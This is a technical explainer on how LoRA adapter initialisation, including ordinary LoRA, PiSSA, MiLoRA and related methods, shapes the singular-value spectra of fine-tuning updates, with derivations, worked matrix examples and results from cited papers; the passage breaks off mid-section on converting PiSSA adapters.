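# How SVD-based initialisation and rank pruning shape the spectra of LoRA updates

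## LoRA updates and what their singular values measure

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning large neural networks. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already had general training (pretraining) and trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of solved maths problems. Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which multiplies a layer's input vector to produce its output vector. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in these matrices. LoRA keeps the pretrained matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each one. The correction has a simple algebraic form, so researchers can decompose it after training, and they often treat its structure as evidence of what the model learned.

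### The low-rank correction and its usual start

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. Take a base weight W₀, a pretrained matrix with m rows and n columns. The fine-tuned layer uses

W = W₀ + sBA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Training changes only these two adapter factors. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and the person who trains it chooses r in advance. The scaling factor s is a constant, usually a second chosen number α divided by r. The product BA has as many entries as W₀, but it can carry at most r independent directions. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues studied, the matrix that produces attention queries has 12,288 rows and as many columns, about 151 million entries. A rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304.

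LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the weight change a new task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", so a low-rank update is enough. Hu and colleagues found support for this on WikiSQL, which tests how well a model turns questions into database queries. With adapters on the query and value matrices, GPT-3 scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. With adapters on the query matrix alone, it scored 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4, so the rank needed depends on which matrices have adapters.

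Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product BA is then zero, so the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. If both factors started at zero, neither would change during training, because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) writes out these gradients. Hu and colleagues drew A from a Gaussian distribution. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation page of a popular software library, lists a uniform distribution as the default and the Gaussian as an option. It also lists α divided by the square root of r as an alternative scaling factor.

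### Singular values and directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms in order of strength:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input space, each u is a direction in the output space, and each σ is a non-negative number called a singular value. A term multiplies the input's component along v by σ, and the result is the output's component along u. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank.

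The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), a stretch by 3, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged, a stretch by 1. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1. The first term of the sum has 1.5 in every position, and the second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). In this example each output direction equals its input direction, but that isn't true of every matrix. For a base weight, the terms with the largest singular values are called the principal components, and those with the smallest are called the minor components.

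### Size, spread, direction

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. In the example, it is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16.

Effective rank measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) credits the usual definition to Roy and Vetterli (2007). Each singular value is divided by their sum to give shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). It ranges from 1, when only one singular value is non-zero, to the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero singular values are equal. For example, shares of 3/4 and 1/4 give an effective rank of 1.75. In *GenVLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, ordinary rank-4 LoRA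 updates had an average effective rank of 2.1. Two random factors of that shape would give four nearly equal singular values and an effective rank close to 4, so the concentration arose in training.

Papers use this name and similar ones for different quantities. *Calibrating and Rotating* (2025) also cites Roy and Vetterli, but it squares the singular values before taking shares and reports the entropy itself rather than its exponential. Squaring gives the large values more weight, which lowers the exponential of the entropy from 1.75 to 1.38 in the example. Another measure, the stable rank, is the sum of the ratios of the singular values to the largest one, usually with the values squared first, which gives 1.11 in the example. *ER-LoRA* (2025) shows that the stable rank never exceeds the entropy-based measure. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When *Calibrating and Rotating*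 compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and a variant called DoRA, it found the stable rank ambiguous, while the entropy was highest for full fine-tuning, slightly lower for DoRA and much lower for LoRA.

None of these counts measures direction. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) makes this point about a close relative of effective rank, which depends only on the singular values. Two updates can have the same singular values and act on entirely different features.

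For direction, Hu and colleagues used the overlap between two subspaces. Put i perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace into the columns of a matrix U, and j that span the other into V. The overlap is

‖UᵀV‖²_F / min(i, j)

which is 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 when the two are perpendicular. For two lines it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so lines at 45 degrees overlap by one half.

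An overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be by chance. If d perpendicular axes are drawn at random in a d-dimensional space, the squared lengths of a fixed unit vector's projections onto them add up to 1. No axis is favoured, so each receives 1/d on average, and any r of them together receive r/d. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) applies this to BERT-base, a small language model with d = 768. A random subspace of rank 8 captures about 1% of a fixed signal, here the variation that separates the classes of a labelled dataset. Directions taken from the model's own activations captured up to 84%.

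By the same reasoning, the average overlap between two random subspaces is the larger of their dimensions divided by d. Hu and colleagues compared the top four directions of an update with the top tenth of the base weight's directions. They found an overlap barely above 0.2 and concluded that the update does not contain the base weight's top directions. But random subspaces of these sizes would overlap by only 0.1 on average, because the larger one fills a tenth of the space. The update may therefore lean mildly towards those directions.

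### The amplification factor

Hu and colleagues also wanted to know how strongly an update acts compared with what the base weight already did in the same directions. Let U and V now hold the left and right singular vectors of the update ΔW. The small matrix UᵀW₀V keeps only the part of the base weight that maps those input directions to those output directions. The amplification factor is the ratio

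‖ΔW‖_F / ‖UᵀW₀V‖_F

For the query matrix in GPT-3's 48th layer, the rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91, about 21.5 times the base weight's norm of 0.32 within the update's directions. Within its own top four directions, the base weight had a norm of 21.67. Hu and colleagues concluded that the update strengthens features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised. At rank 64 the ratio was only about 2 (3.57 to 1.90), which they took as a sign that most of the additional directions were unnecessary.

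Projecting the base weight onto r random directions on both the input and output sides shrinks its norm to a chance level of roughly r/d of its full value. With a full norm of 61.95 and d = 12,288, that predicts 0.02 at rank 4 and 0.32 at rank 64; Hu and colleagues measured 0.02 and 0.33. For a LLaMA2-7B matrix, the same rule predicts 1.52, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured 1.50 in *MiLoRA*.

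The base weight's component in the rank-4 update's directions has a size of 0.32, about sixteen times what chance would give, which supports the claim that the update builds on existing features. The factor of 21.5 does not support it by itself. A random update of the same size would have a factor of about 340, because the base weight's component in random directions is tiny. A high factor can mean that the update strengthens a weak feature or that it writes in directions where the base weight was close to zero, and we can only tell which by comparing the denominator with chance. Some of the fall from 21.5 to 2 is also arithmetic, because the denominator expected by chance grows sixteenfold between rank 4 and rank 64 whatever the update contains.

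### Three matrices under one name

All these measures are computed from a matrix, but researchers loosely call three different matrices "the update" or "the adapter". In the table, B₀ and A₀ are the factors before training.

| Matrix | Formula | Before training, if B₀A₀ = 0 | Before training, if B₀A₀ ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored product | sBA | zero | sB₀A₀ |
| Net update (ΔW) | s(BA − B₀A₀) | zero | zero |
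| Merged weight | W₀ + ΔW | W₀ | W₀ |

Under the usual initialisation, the stored product and the net update are the same matrix at every step, so one name can serve for both. They differ under PiSSA, which initialises the adapter from the principal components of the base weight, and under MiLoRA, which uses the minor components. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) subtracts the starting product from the frozen weight so that the model's initial behaviour is unchanged. The layer is then the frozen residual W₀ − sB₀A₀ plus the trainable sBA. After training, the change from the pretrained weight is sBA − sB₀A₀, a difference between two products of rank r, so its rank can reach 2r.

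The earlier 2 by 2 matrix shows how much the singular values of the stored product and the net update can differ. Let it be the base weight, with r = 1 and s = 1, and start the adapter from the larger component, with B₀ = (1.5, 1.5) as a column and A₀ = (1, 1) as a row. Before training, the stored product already has a singular value of 3, although the net update is zero. Suppose training then moves B to (1.5, 1.7) and A to (1, 1.1). The stored product now has one nonzero singular value, 3.37, almost all of which comes from the base weight. The net update has two, 0.44 and 0.07.

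Meng and colleagues recommend converting a trained PiSSA adapter into an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2r before sharing it, so that users can attach it to the unmodified base model. Multiplying the factors in a published adapter gives the net update if the adapter was converted, and the stored product if it was saved directly. The doubled rank also affects the amplification factor, because Wang and colleagues measure the size of the update only within its top r directions. This covers all of a rank-r update but leaves out part of one with rank 2r.

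The deployed model runs on the merged weight, but the spectrum of that matrix shows little of what fine-tuning changed. In the GPT-3 layer above, the rank-4 update has about 11% of the base weight's norm, so the largest singular values of the merged matrix mostly reflect pretraining. The net update isolates the change, so "update spectrum" below means the singular values of the net update together with their directions.

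### Why B and A have no meaningful spectrum of their own

Although the file contains B and A separately, decomposing either one directly does not give the singular values of the update, because different pairs of factors can have the same product. For any invertible r by r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged. For example, one can double B and halve A. A suitable M can even make every singular value of B equal to 1 without changing the model.

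Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows how this affects scores read from single factors. One way to judge the importance of a rank component is to delete its column of B and the matching row of A, then measure how much the product changes. Kim proves that, depending on M, this change can be any size at or above the smallest non-zero singular value of the product. *GPart* (2026) finds the same weakness in methods that route or merge adapters by their raw factors. Taking the SVD of the product largely removes this weakness, because the decomposition is unique up to the signs of the vectors when the singular values are distinct.

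*LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the subspace each factor spans stays the same under every such replacement. The ranking of directions within that subspace can change. Hu and colleagues reported that adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 share a top direction, with an overlap above 0.5, but they ran the decomposition on A alone. Their result therefore describes the particular factors that training produced, and another factorisation of the same update could put a different direction first.

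The net update avoids these problems, but it still reflects choices made before training. With the usual initialisation, the chosen r caps its rank. He et al. group LoRA variants partly by what they adjust, and methods in two of their groups do more than cap the rank. Methods such as PiSSA choose the starting factors, while methods such as AdaLoRA remove rank during training until the adapters fit a preset budget. Interpreting a measured spectrum therefore requires identifying which parts of it the method fixed before training began.

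## Why the starting point limits where an update can go

An adapter's starting factors still affect its update after training has changed every number in them. Ordinary LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA initialise these factors differently, but one short derivation covers all three.

### Three parts of the net update

Take s = 1 for simplicity. Let dB and dA be the changes that training makes to the factors, so that B = B₀ + dB and A = A₀ + dA. Multiplying out BA and subtracting B₀A₀ leaves

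ΔW = dB·A₀ + B₀·dA + dB·dA

Every row of dB·A₀ is a weighted sum of the rows of A₀, so this part of the update responds only to input directions in the row space of A₀. Every column of B₀·dA is a weighted sum of the columns of B₀, so this part writes only to output directions in the column space of B₀. Only dB·dA can connect an input direction outside the row space of A₀ to an output direction outside the column space of B₀. This term is a product of two changes, so it stays small as long as the changes are small relative to the starting factors.

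This split holds for any optimiser and any number of steps. The gradient determines how large each part becomes.

### The first gradient step

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix. Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent changes the weight by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. An adapter instead trains B and A, whose gradients are GAᵀ and BᵀG by the chain rule. The first step therefore gives dB = −ηGA₀ᵀ and dA = −ηB₀ᵀG.

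Under the usual start B₀ is zero, so A doesn't move in the first step, and

ΔW = −ηGA₀ᵀA₀

This update lies wholly in the row space of the random A₀. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) shows that the average of A₀ᵀA₀ over many draws from the default uniform distribution is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the random start favours no input direction on average. But each run uses only one draw. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and r = 16, A₀ᵀA₀ for that draw multiplies the gradient by about one third along 16 directions and by zero along the other 4,080.

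PiSSA and MiLoRA take r singular components of the base weight. Let U and V hold their output and input directions, and let S be the diagonal matrix of their singular values. Both methods share the singular values equally between the factors, so B₀ = US^½ and A₀ = S^½Vᵀ. Substituting these gives

ΔW ≈ −η(GVSVᵀ + USUᵀG)

The approximation leaves out dB·dA, which is proportional to η² in this step.

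The formula is easier to interpret in the base weight's own singular directions. Let gᵢⱼ be the part of the gradient that connects input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ. Full fine-tuning would change that connection by −ηgᵢⱼ, whatever i and j are. The adapter's change depends on which directions the method chose:

| Directions among the r chosen components | First-order change |
|---|---|
| Both uᵢ and vⱼ | −η(σᵢ + σⱼ)gᵢⱼ |
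| Only uᵢ | −ησᵢgᵢⱼ |
| Only vⱼ | −ησⱼgᵢⱼ |
| Neither | 0 |

The singular values act as separate learning rates, so a chosen component with a singular value of 10 learns ten times as fast as one with a singular value of 1. Connections outside the chosen directions don't learn to first order. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) attributes PiSSA's main advantage to this weighting.

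The gradients that Meng and colleagues recorded on three 7-billion-parameter models fit the formulas. Ordinary LoRA's gradient norm started close to zero, then rose and fell. PiSSA's gradient norm stayed higher throughout training, at ranks from 1 to 128.

### One gradient, four spectra

A three-by-three example shows how much the starting point can change the result. The base weight is diagonal with entries 10, 3 and 1, so its singular directions are the coordinate axes. The rank r is 1, and every entry of G is 1.

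Full fine-tuning changes every entry by −η. The resulting matrix has one non-zero singular value, 3η.

Starting from the largest component puts √10 in the first position of both factors and zeros elsewhere. To first order, the update is −10η times the matrix with rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The non-zero eigenvalues of that matrix are the roots of λ² − 2λ − 2 = 0, which are 1 + √3 and 1 − √3, or about 2.73 and −0.73. The matrix is symmetric, so its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and the update's non-zero singular values are about 27.3η and 7.3η.

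Starting from the smallest component gives the same pattern in the opposite corner, with a multiplier of 1 instead of 10. The update's singular values are then about 2.73η and 0.73η.

For ordinary LoRA, suppose the random draw is A₀ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each entry of GA₀ᵀ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so every row of the update is −1.4η times A₀. Since A₀ has length 1, the update's only nonzero singular value is 1.4√3η, or about 2.42η.

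| Start | Singular values after one step | Leading input direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3η | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |
| Largest component | 27.3η and 7.3η | (0.89, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Smallest component | 2.73η and 0.73η | (0.33, 0.33, 0.89) |
| Ordinary LoRA | 2.42η | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The same gradient produced four spectra. The two SVD starts have an effective rank of about 1.67, although the gradient has rank 1, so the second singular value comes from the initialisation method. Under ordinary LoRA, the update's only input direction is the one drawn at random at initialisation. Someone who decomposed that update to find the feature it detects would recover this random direction.

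### What Adam changes

Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each entry's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. In the first step, every entry with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size.

Adam leaves the limits on direction unchanged, because dB·A₀ stays in the row space of A₀ whatever dB is, and B₀·dA stays in the column space of B₀. But it changes the weighting. Under an SVD start, the gradient for B is GVS^½, so the square root of a singular value scales each column. Adam's division cancels that scale, and multiplying dB by A₀ = S^½Vᵀ then brings back one square root. The same happens with the update to A. The effective learning rates therefore scale roughly with the square roots of the singular values instead of the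 singular values themselves.

In the example, Adam's first step from the largest component has singular values of about 8.6η and 2.3η. From the smallest component, they remain 2.73η and 0.73η, so the steps from the two starting points differ by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10. The square-root rule is only approximate in later steps, because entries whose gradients keep changing sign move less than those with steady gradients.

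Tuning the learning rate can remove a difference in overall size, but not the differences between components within one adapter. If an adapter starts from the components with singular values 10 and 3, the first component learns faster than the second at every learning rate.

### A bias, not a strict constraint

Training can move the update outside the starting directions through the dB·dA term. In the example, when the adapter starts from the largest component and trains by plain gradient descent with η = 0.01, one step changes the entries that connect the first axis to the other two by −0.099. The four entries that involve only the second and third axes change by 0.001, about 1% as much, entirely because of dB·dA. If the gradient stays the same for ten steps, these changes become about −0.80 and 0.077, and the ratio rises to nearly 10%. A single step at η = 0.1 gives a similar ratio, 11%.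 The ratio grows as either the learning rate or the length of training increases.

Ordinary LoRA leaves its starting directions more slowly under plain gradient descent. The gradient for A is BᵀG, and B starts at zero, so A can't move much until B has grown. The change in A is therefore proportional to η², and dB·dA to η³. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* that Adam speeds this up because its normalisation compensates for small gradients. Once B is no longer zero, A can take steps of normal size.

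A starting point can also miss a gradient entirely. Suppose the only non-zero entry of G is the one that connects the second axis to itself. Starts from the largest and smallest components then have zero gradients for both factors, and neither adapter moves. The hand-picked A₀ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) misses this gradient too, but a random draw would almost never contain an exact zero. *LoRA-FA* (2023) argues that random starts capture part of any gradient fixed in advance, on average a share equal to r divided by the number of inputs. An SVD start rarely misses a real gradient entirely, but it can still miss most of a task's gradient at first.

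LoRA-FA turns the bias into a strict constraint by freezing A and training only B. Because dA is always zero, the update stays in the row space of A₀ however long training lasts.

How much this constraint hurts performance depends on the task. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, tested it on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. On the GLUE language-understanding tasks, rank-8 adapters with a frozen random A averaged 87.4, against 87.2 for ordinary LoRA. Freezing a random B and training A gave 85.1. But with an image model on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, a frozen random A reached 79.9% accuracy on the kind of images it had trained on, while ordinary LoRA reached 87.3%. Doubling the frozen adapter's rank to 16 raised accuracy only to 80.5%, so the number of trainable parameters doesn't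 explain the gap.

A frozen A also performs worse when it is initialised by SVD than when it is random. With Llama3-8B at rank 128, LoRA-FA scored 75.6 on the GSM8K maths problems with a random A and 70.2 with a PiSSA-style one. The paper's explanation is that PiSSA's two factors are designed to adapt together. The derivation is consistent with this, since freezing A removes B₀·dA and leaves only the input directions set by PiSSA. The comparison can't separate the effect of those directions from the effect of their unequal weights.

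When both factors are trainable, an update can move far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues cite a finding from work on another method, SDC-LoRA, that updates can drift towards the base weight's principal directions even with MiLoRA initialisation.

### Similar seeds, similar A

In the first-order formula for ordinary LoRA, −ηGA₀ᵀA₀, the update's input directions come from the random draw of A₀ and its output directions come from the gradient G. Runs with the same seed should therefore end with similar A matrices, even on different tasks. Runs on the same task should end with similar B matrices, even with different seeds, provided that a few output directions dominate the gradient.

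Zhu and colleagues found this pattern when they trained adapters on RoBERTa-large in three ways: on one GLUE task with five random seeds, on four tasks with the same starting factors, and on four tasks with different starting factors. They used the subspace overlap defined earlier to compare the trained matrices. The B matrices were similar only when the task was the same, whereas the A matrices were similar only when they had started from the same values.

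Zhu and colleagues started B at zero and A at random values. That difference alone could have produced the pattern that led them to conclude that B is "predominantly responsible for learning". In their control experiment, they started A at zero and B at random values, and the pattern largely reversed. The formula predicts this, because the first step is then −ηB₀B₀ᵀG, whose output directions come from the random B₀ and whose input directions come from the gradient.

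Some asymmetry remained. Across seeds on the same task, the A matrices that started from zero were less similar to one another, on average, than the B matrices had been under the usual initialisation. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for their view that B matters more. A real difference between the factors is therefore still possible, but most of the contrast in the original experiment depended on the initialisation.

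The same dependence on the seed appears in a larger model. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) compared LLaMA2-7B adapters trained for classification and for summarisation. Their A matrices were highly similar when they started from the same values. The paper attributes this to the shared start rather than to shared knowledge, which weakens a common reason for reusing one A across tasks.

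Liu and colleagues looked at the update itself rather than at separate factors. They trained rank-16 adapters on maths problems with eight Llama and Qwen models, and measured how far the update's singular subspaces turned after the fifth step. The subspaces generally turned more on the side of the factor that had started at zero, which is the output side for B and the input side for A. At small learning rates, they turned much faster under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, and the gap narrowed as the learning rate increased.

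*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same first-order expansion in its proofs and tracks A during reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When B₀ was zero and A₀ held either the principal or the minor input directions of the base weight, A stayed close to its starting directions. Adapters that started from directions unrelated to the base weight remained unrelated to it, so training didn't pull A towards the principal or the minor directions.

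Small steps may explain much of this persistence. The peak learning rate was 0.00001. In a layer with 1,536 inputs, a typical entry of A₀ was about 0.026, so Adam would need roughly 2,500 updates in a constant direction to change such an entry by an amount equal to its own size. With a learning rate twenty times higher, the same change could take about 130 updates.

### What a stable norm can show

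Subedi and colleagues report another sign that the starting point persists. Their method starts A from directions in the model's activations, with B at zero. After three epochs (passes through the training data), it replaces A's rows with perpendicular rows of unit length without changing the product BA. In classification runs with BERT-base, the norm of A stayed within 5% of its initial value until that replacement. These runs were short, however. The few-shot experiments used at most 256 examples in batches of 16, so three epochs took at most 48 steps.

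A row's direction can change a lot while its norm barely changes. A row that goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) keeps its length but turns by 90 degrees. Even if a row keeps its original component, adding a perpendicular component that lengthens the row by only 5% turns it by about 18 degrees.

Subedi and colleagues also inferred the norm indirectly, from the distance between AAᵀ and the identity matrix. The rows of A were so short that AAᵀ was close to zero, and this distance would have been almost the same whichever way the rows pointed. The authors acknowledge that they can't tell from this measurement whether the rows had become unequal or correlated.

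In the same study's reasoning runs, with Llama-3.1-8B, the start didn't persist in this way. By the end of the third epoch, the norm of A in the median adapter had grown to 5.7 times its initial value, so the change dA was at least 4.7 times as large as A₀. A had also become concentrated on about two of its eight directions, or fewer. The change could easily exceed this start because the start's norm was about 17 times smaller than that of an ordinary LoRA start in the same model. How long a start shapes the update therefore depends on its size as well as its direction.

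## Starting from the largest or smallest singular components: PiSSA and MiLoRA

PiSSA and MiLoRA use the same procedure, but PiSSA trains the r largest singular components of the base weight and MiLoRA trains the r smallest.

### The procedure

Both methods prepare a layer in four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the base weight W₀.
2. Select r components, with output directions U, input directions V and singular values S.
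3. Give each factor the square root of every selected singular value, so that B₀ = US^½ and A₀ = S^½Vᵀ. Their product is USVᵀ, the selected part of W₀.
4. Subtract that product from W₀ and freeze the remainder, which is the residual weight.

Training then changes B and A as in ordinary LoRA. Meng and colleagues swap the two letters, so their A is B here.

As an example, take a diagonal base weight with entries 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, and let r = 2:

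| Method | Non-zero entries in each factor | Starting product | Frozen residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | 3 and 2 | 9 and 4 | 1 and 0.25 |
| MiLoRA | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.25 | 9 and 4 |

In a real layer, r is a much smaller fraction of the number of singular components. Wang and colleagues measured a query matrix in LLaMA2-7B with 4,096 components and a Frobenius norm of 97.36. Its 64 largest components, 1.6% of the total, have a norm of 43.64 and account for 20% of the sum of squared singular values. Even PiSSA, which trains the largest components, would therefore freeze the other 80% at rank 64.

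The procedure above assumes a scaling factor s of 1, which Meng and colleagues obtain by setting α equal to r. For any other s, dividing both factors by √s keeps their scaled starting product equal to the selected components.

Dropout randomly zeroes some of the adapter's inputs during training. In ordinary LoRA this disturbs only a small correction, but a PiSSA adapter carries the strongest components of the pretrained layer. Meng and colleagues therefore set dropout to zero in the guide to their code, *Principal Singular values and Singular vectors Adaptation* (2025).

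The other setting is weight decay, which shrinks every trainable parameter slightly at each step. Meng and colleagues train without it. With AdamW, a decay of 0.01 and a constant learning rate of 0.0001 would shrink PiSSA's starting product by about 2% over 10,000 steps, even if every gradient were zero and the model learned nothing from the data. The net update would then contain the base weight's largest components with a negative sign.

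### One premise, two conclusions

Both papers assume that a layer's largest singular components carry its most important content and that the smallest are closer to noise. Meng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should act on the largest components. They argue that LoRA's usual initialisation wastes early steps because its gradients are small or point in random directions, and that an adapter holding the largest components should learn faster and behave more like full fine-tuning.

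The PiSSA paper first compared PiSSA with LoRA on a small network trained to recognise odd handwritten digits and then fine-tuned on even ones. PiSSA reached a lower loss than LoRA in the same number of steps. With LLaMA2-7B, PiSSA's loss fell rapidly in the first 100 steps and stayed below LoRA's throughout training.

The evidence that PiSSA converges quickly is stronger than the evidence that it resembles full fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues support the resemblance by pointing to similar trends in the loss and the gradient norm. But PiSSA's gradient norm comes from derivatives with respect to B and A, and the starting singular values scale these derivatives up, whereas full fine-tuning's comes from derivatives with respect to the whole weight matrix. The two curves can have the same shape while the weights move in different directions. The first-order formula in the previous section implies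 that the weight updates must differ at first, because PiSSA can't yet change connections that lie wholly outside its selected directions.

Wang and colleagues start from the same premise, that the large components hold what the model learned in pretraining, but conclude that fine-tuning should leave them alone and use the small ones. They cite earlier findings that models can perform as well or better when only the principal components of their weights remain. They also suspect that random initialisation can overwrite important pretrained features. MiLoRA is also simpler to set up, because only the rank has to be chosen and there is no scaling factor or random distribution to tune.

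The MiLoRA paper tests whether MiLoRA preserves pretrained knowledge by fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on maths problems and comparing its next-token predictions on Wikipedia text with the base model's. The comparison uses cross-entropy, which is lower when the predictions are closer. MiLoRA scored 2.54, LoRA 3.24 and PiSSA 6.07. A model that had forgotten nothing would still score above zero because the base model's own predictions are uncertain, so only the differences between the scores are informative.

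This ranking fits MiLoRA's aim, but the choice of directions may not explain it. PiSSA's larger singular values produce larger steps at the same learning rate, and a larger change can cause more forgetting whatever its direction. Benchmark scores don't settle the disagreement, since each paper reports better results for its own method under its own training settings.

### What the frozen residual protects

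Freezing the principal components fixes their stored values, but the layer's response to them can still change because the layer adds the adapter's output to that of the residual weight. The adapter can therefore counteract anything in the residual. In the four-by-four example, a trained MiLoRA adapter could put −9 in the first position and cancel the largest component. Even the first training step can connect a principal input direction to a minor output direction.

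Wang and colleagues considered a stricter version of MiLoRA that would keep the trainable part orthogonal to the principal part throughout training. They chose instead to guide training through the initialisation alone, which they describe as simpler, more efficient and more flexible.

The strict version could make the adapter much less flexible. If the update to a square matrix had to stay perpendicular to the principal components on both the input and output sides, it could only change connections among the r minor directions, which leaves r² free numbers. At rank 32, that is 1,024, compared with 262,144 trainable numbers in an unconstrained rank-32 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

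A newer method, MiCA (Minor Component Adaptation), imposes the constraint on the output side only. According to Hugging Face's documentation, MiCA sets B to the r minor output directions and freezes it, then trains A from zero. The update can depend on any input direction, but its output always lies in the span of those r directions. The product BA starts at zero, so nothing needs to be subtracted from the base weight. The columns of B are perpendicular and have unit length, so the update's singular values are those of A multiplied by s.

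MiCA also avoids a weakness in MiLoRA's initialisation. If a base weight had r singular values equal to zero, both MiLoRA factors would start at zero and neither would ever train. Singular values close to zero would only slow training, and would slow it much less under Adam than under plain gradient descent.

### Exact and approximate starts

An exact SVD is slow for large matrices, taking about 435 seconds at every rank in Meng and colleagues' timings. They therefore also offer fast SVD, a randomised method that multiplies the matrix by a small set of random vectors to find a subspace containing most of its strongest directions. It then decomposes the matrix only within that subspace. Further rounds of multiplication improve the accuracy. At rank 16, initialisation took 5.6 seconds with one round and 7.7 seconds with sixteen.

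An approximate SVD makes the starting factors slightly inexact, but this had little effect on training. At rank 128, the final training loss was 0.2301 with one round, 0.2266 with sixteen and 0.2264 with the exact SVD. The approximation doesn't change the model's initial outputs as long as the residual weight is the base weight minus the approximate product, because any error in the adapter is then cancelled by an equal and opposite error in the residual.

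Fast SVD finds the largest components, so it can't directly supply the smallest ones that MiLoRA uses. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that the decomposition took under six minutes, which is short compared with the 3.58 hours that LoRA took to train on the same maths task.

PiSSA can also reduce the error from quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights to a small set of values. Meng and colleagues' quantised version, QPiSSA, stores the residual in 4 bits and keeps the adapter at full precision. The residual lacks the base weight's largest singular components, so its values span a narrower range and rounding changes them less. On LLaMA2-7B at rank 128, QPiSSA reduced the rounding error by 10.7% compared with quantising the whole base weight. Five rounds of alternately quantising the residual and recomputing the adapter increased the reduction to 19.4%.

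Quantisation also makes the update harder to interpret. After several rounds, the starting factors contain part of the rounding error as well as the principal components. Subtracting the starting product still isolates what training changed, but it no longer gives the full difference from the original base weight, which also includes the remaining rounding error. That error can have full rank.

### The same learned change in two adapters

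The earlier 2 by 2 example showed that the singular values of a PiSSA adapter's stored product can come almost entirely from the base weight. The 4 by 4 example shows how the resulting error differs between PiSSA and MiLoRA. Suppose the task requires one new connection, of strength 1, from the second input axis to the third output axis.

Either method can learn exactly this change. In PiSSA, the second row of A has a 2 in its second position, so adding 0.5 to the third entry of B's second column creates the connection. In MiLoRA, the first column of B has a 1 in its third position, so adding 1 to the second entry of A's first row does the same. The two net updates are identical, but the stored products are not:

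| Singular values | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Stored product before training | 9 and 4 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Stored product after training | 9 and 4.12 | 1.41 and 0.25 |
| Net update | 1 | 1 |

The leading component of PiSSA's stored product maps the first axis to itself, which training did not change. The only effect of training on the product's singular values is a rise from 4 to 4.12. The stored product has an effective rank of 1.86, although the learned change has rank 1.

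MiLoRA's stored product is less distorted. Its leading output direction is correct, but its leading input direction lies halfway between the second axis, which the model learned to use, and the third, which was present at initialisation. The product's effective rank is 1.53.

The less training moved the adapter, the more misleading the stored product is. In Meng and colleagues' one-epoch runs, 100,000 examples in batches of 128 gave about 780 steps. The learning rate peaked at 0.00002 and then declined, so Adam could move an entry by about 0.008 in total if its gradient never changed sign. In the LLaMA2-7B query matrix above, a typical entry of PiSSA's starting factors would be roughly 0.03, so the stored product would still mostly reflect the pretrained model.

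Wang and colleagues considered those settings too slow and used their own. After maths fine-tuning at rank 64, PiSSA's net update to this query matrix had a norm of 55.79 within its top 64 directions, compared with 43.64 for the starting product. A stored product from such a run would combine a large learned change with a large pretrained part, and the two couldn't be separated using its spectrum alone.

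For MiLoRA, the starting product in this matrix has a norm of at most about 11. It would reach that value only if all the components outside the top 64 were equally strong, but MiLoRA uses the smallest ones, so the actual norm is lower. The net update's norm was 44.95 within its top 64 directions, so forgetting to subtract the starting product would distort its spectrum much less than with PiSSA. But after a very short run, even a small starting product could be larger than the learned change.

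### Conversion and the doubled rank

To turn a trained PiSSA adapter into an ordinary LoRA adapter, as Meng and colleagues recommend, place B and B₀ side by side and stack A on top of −A₀:

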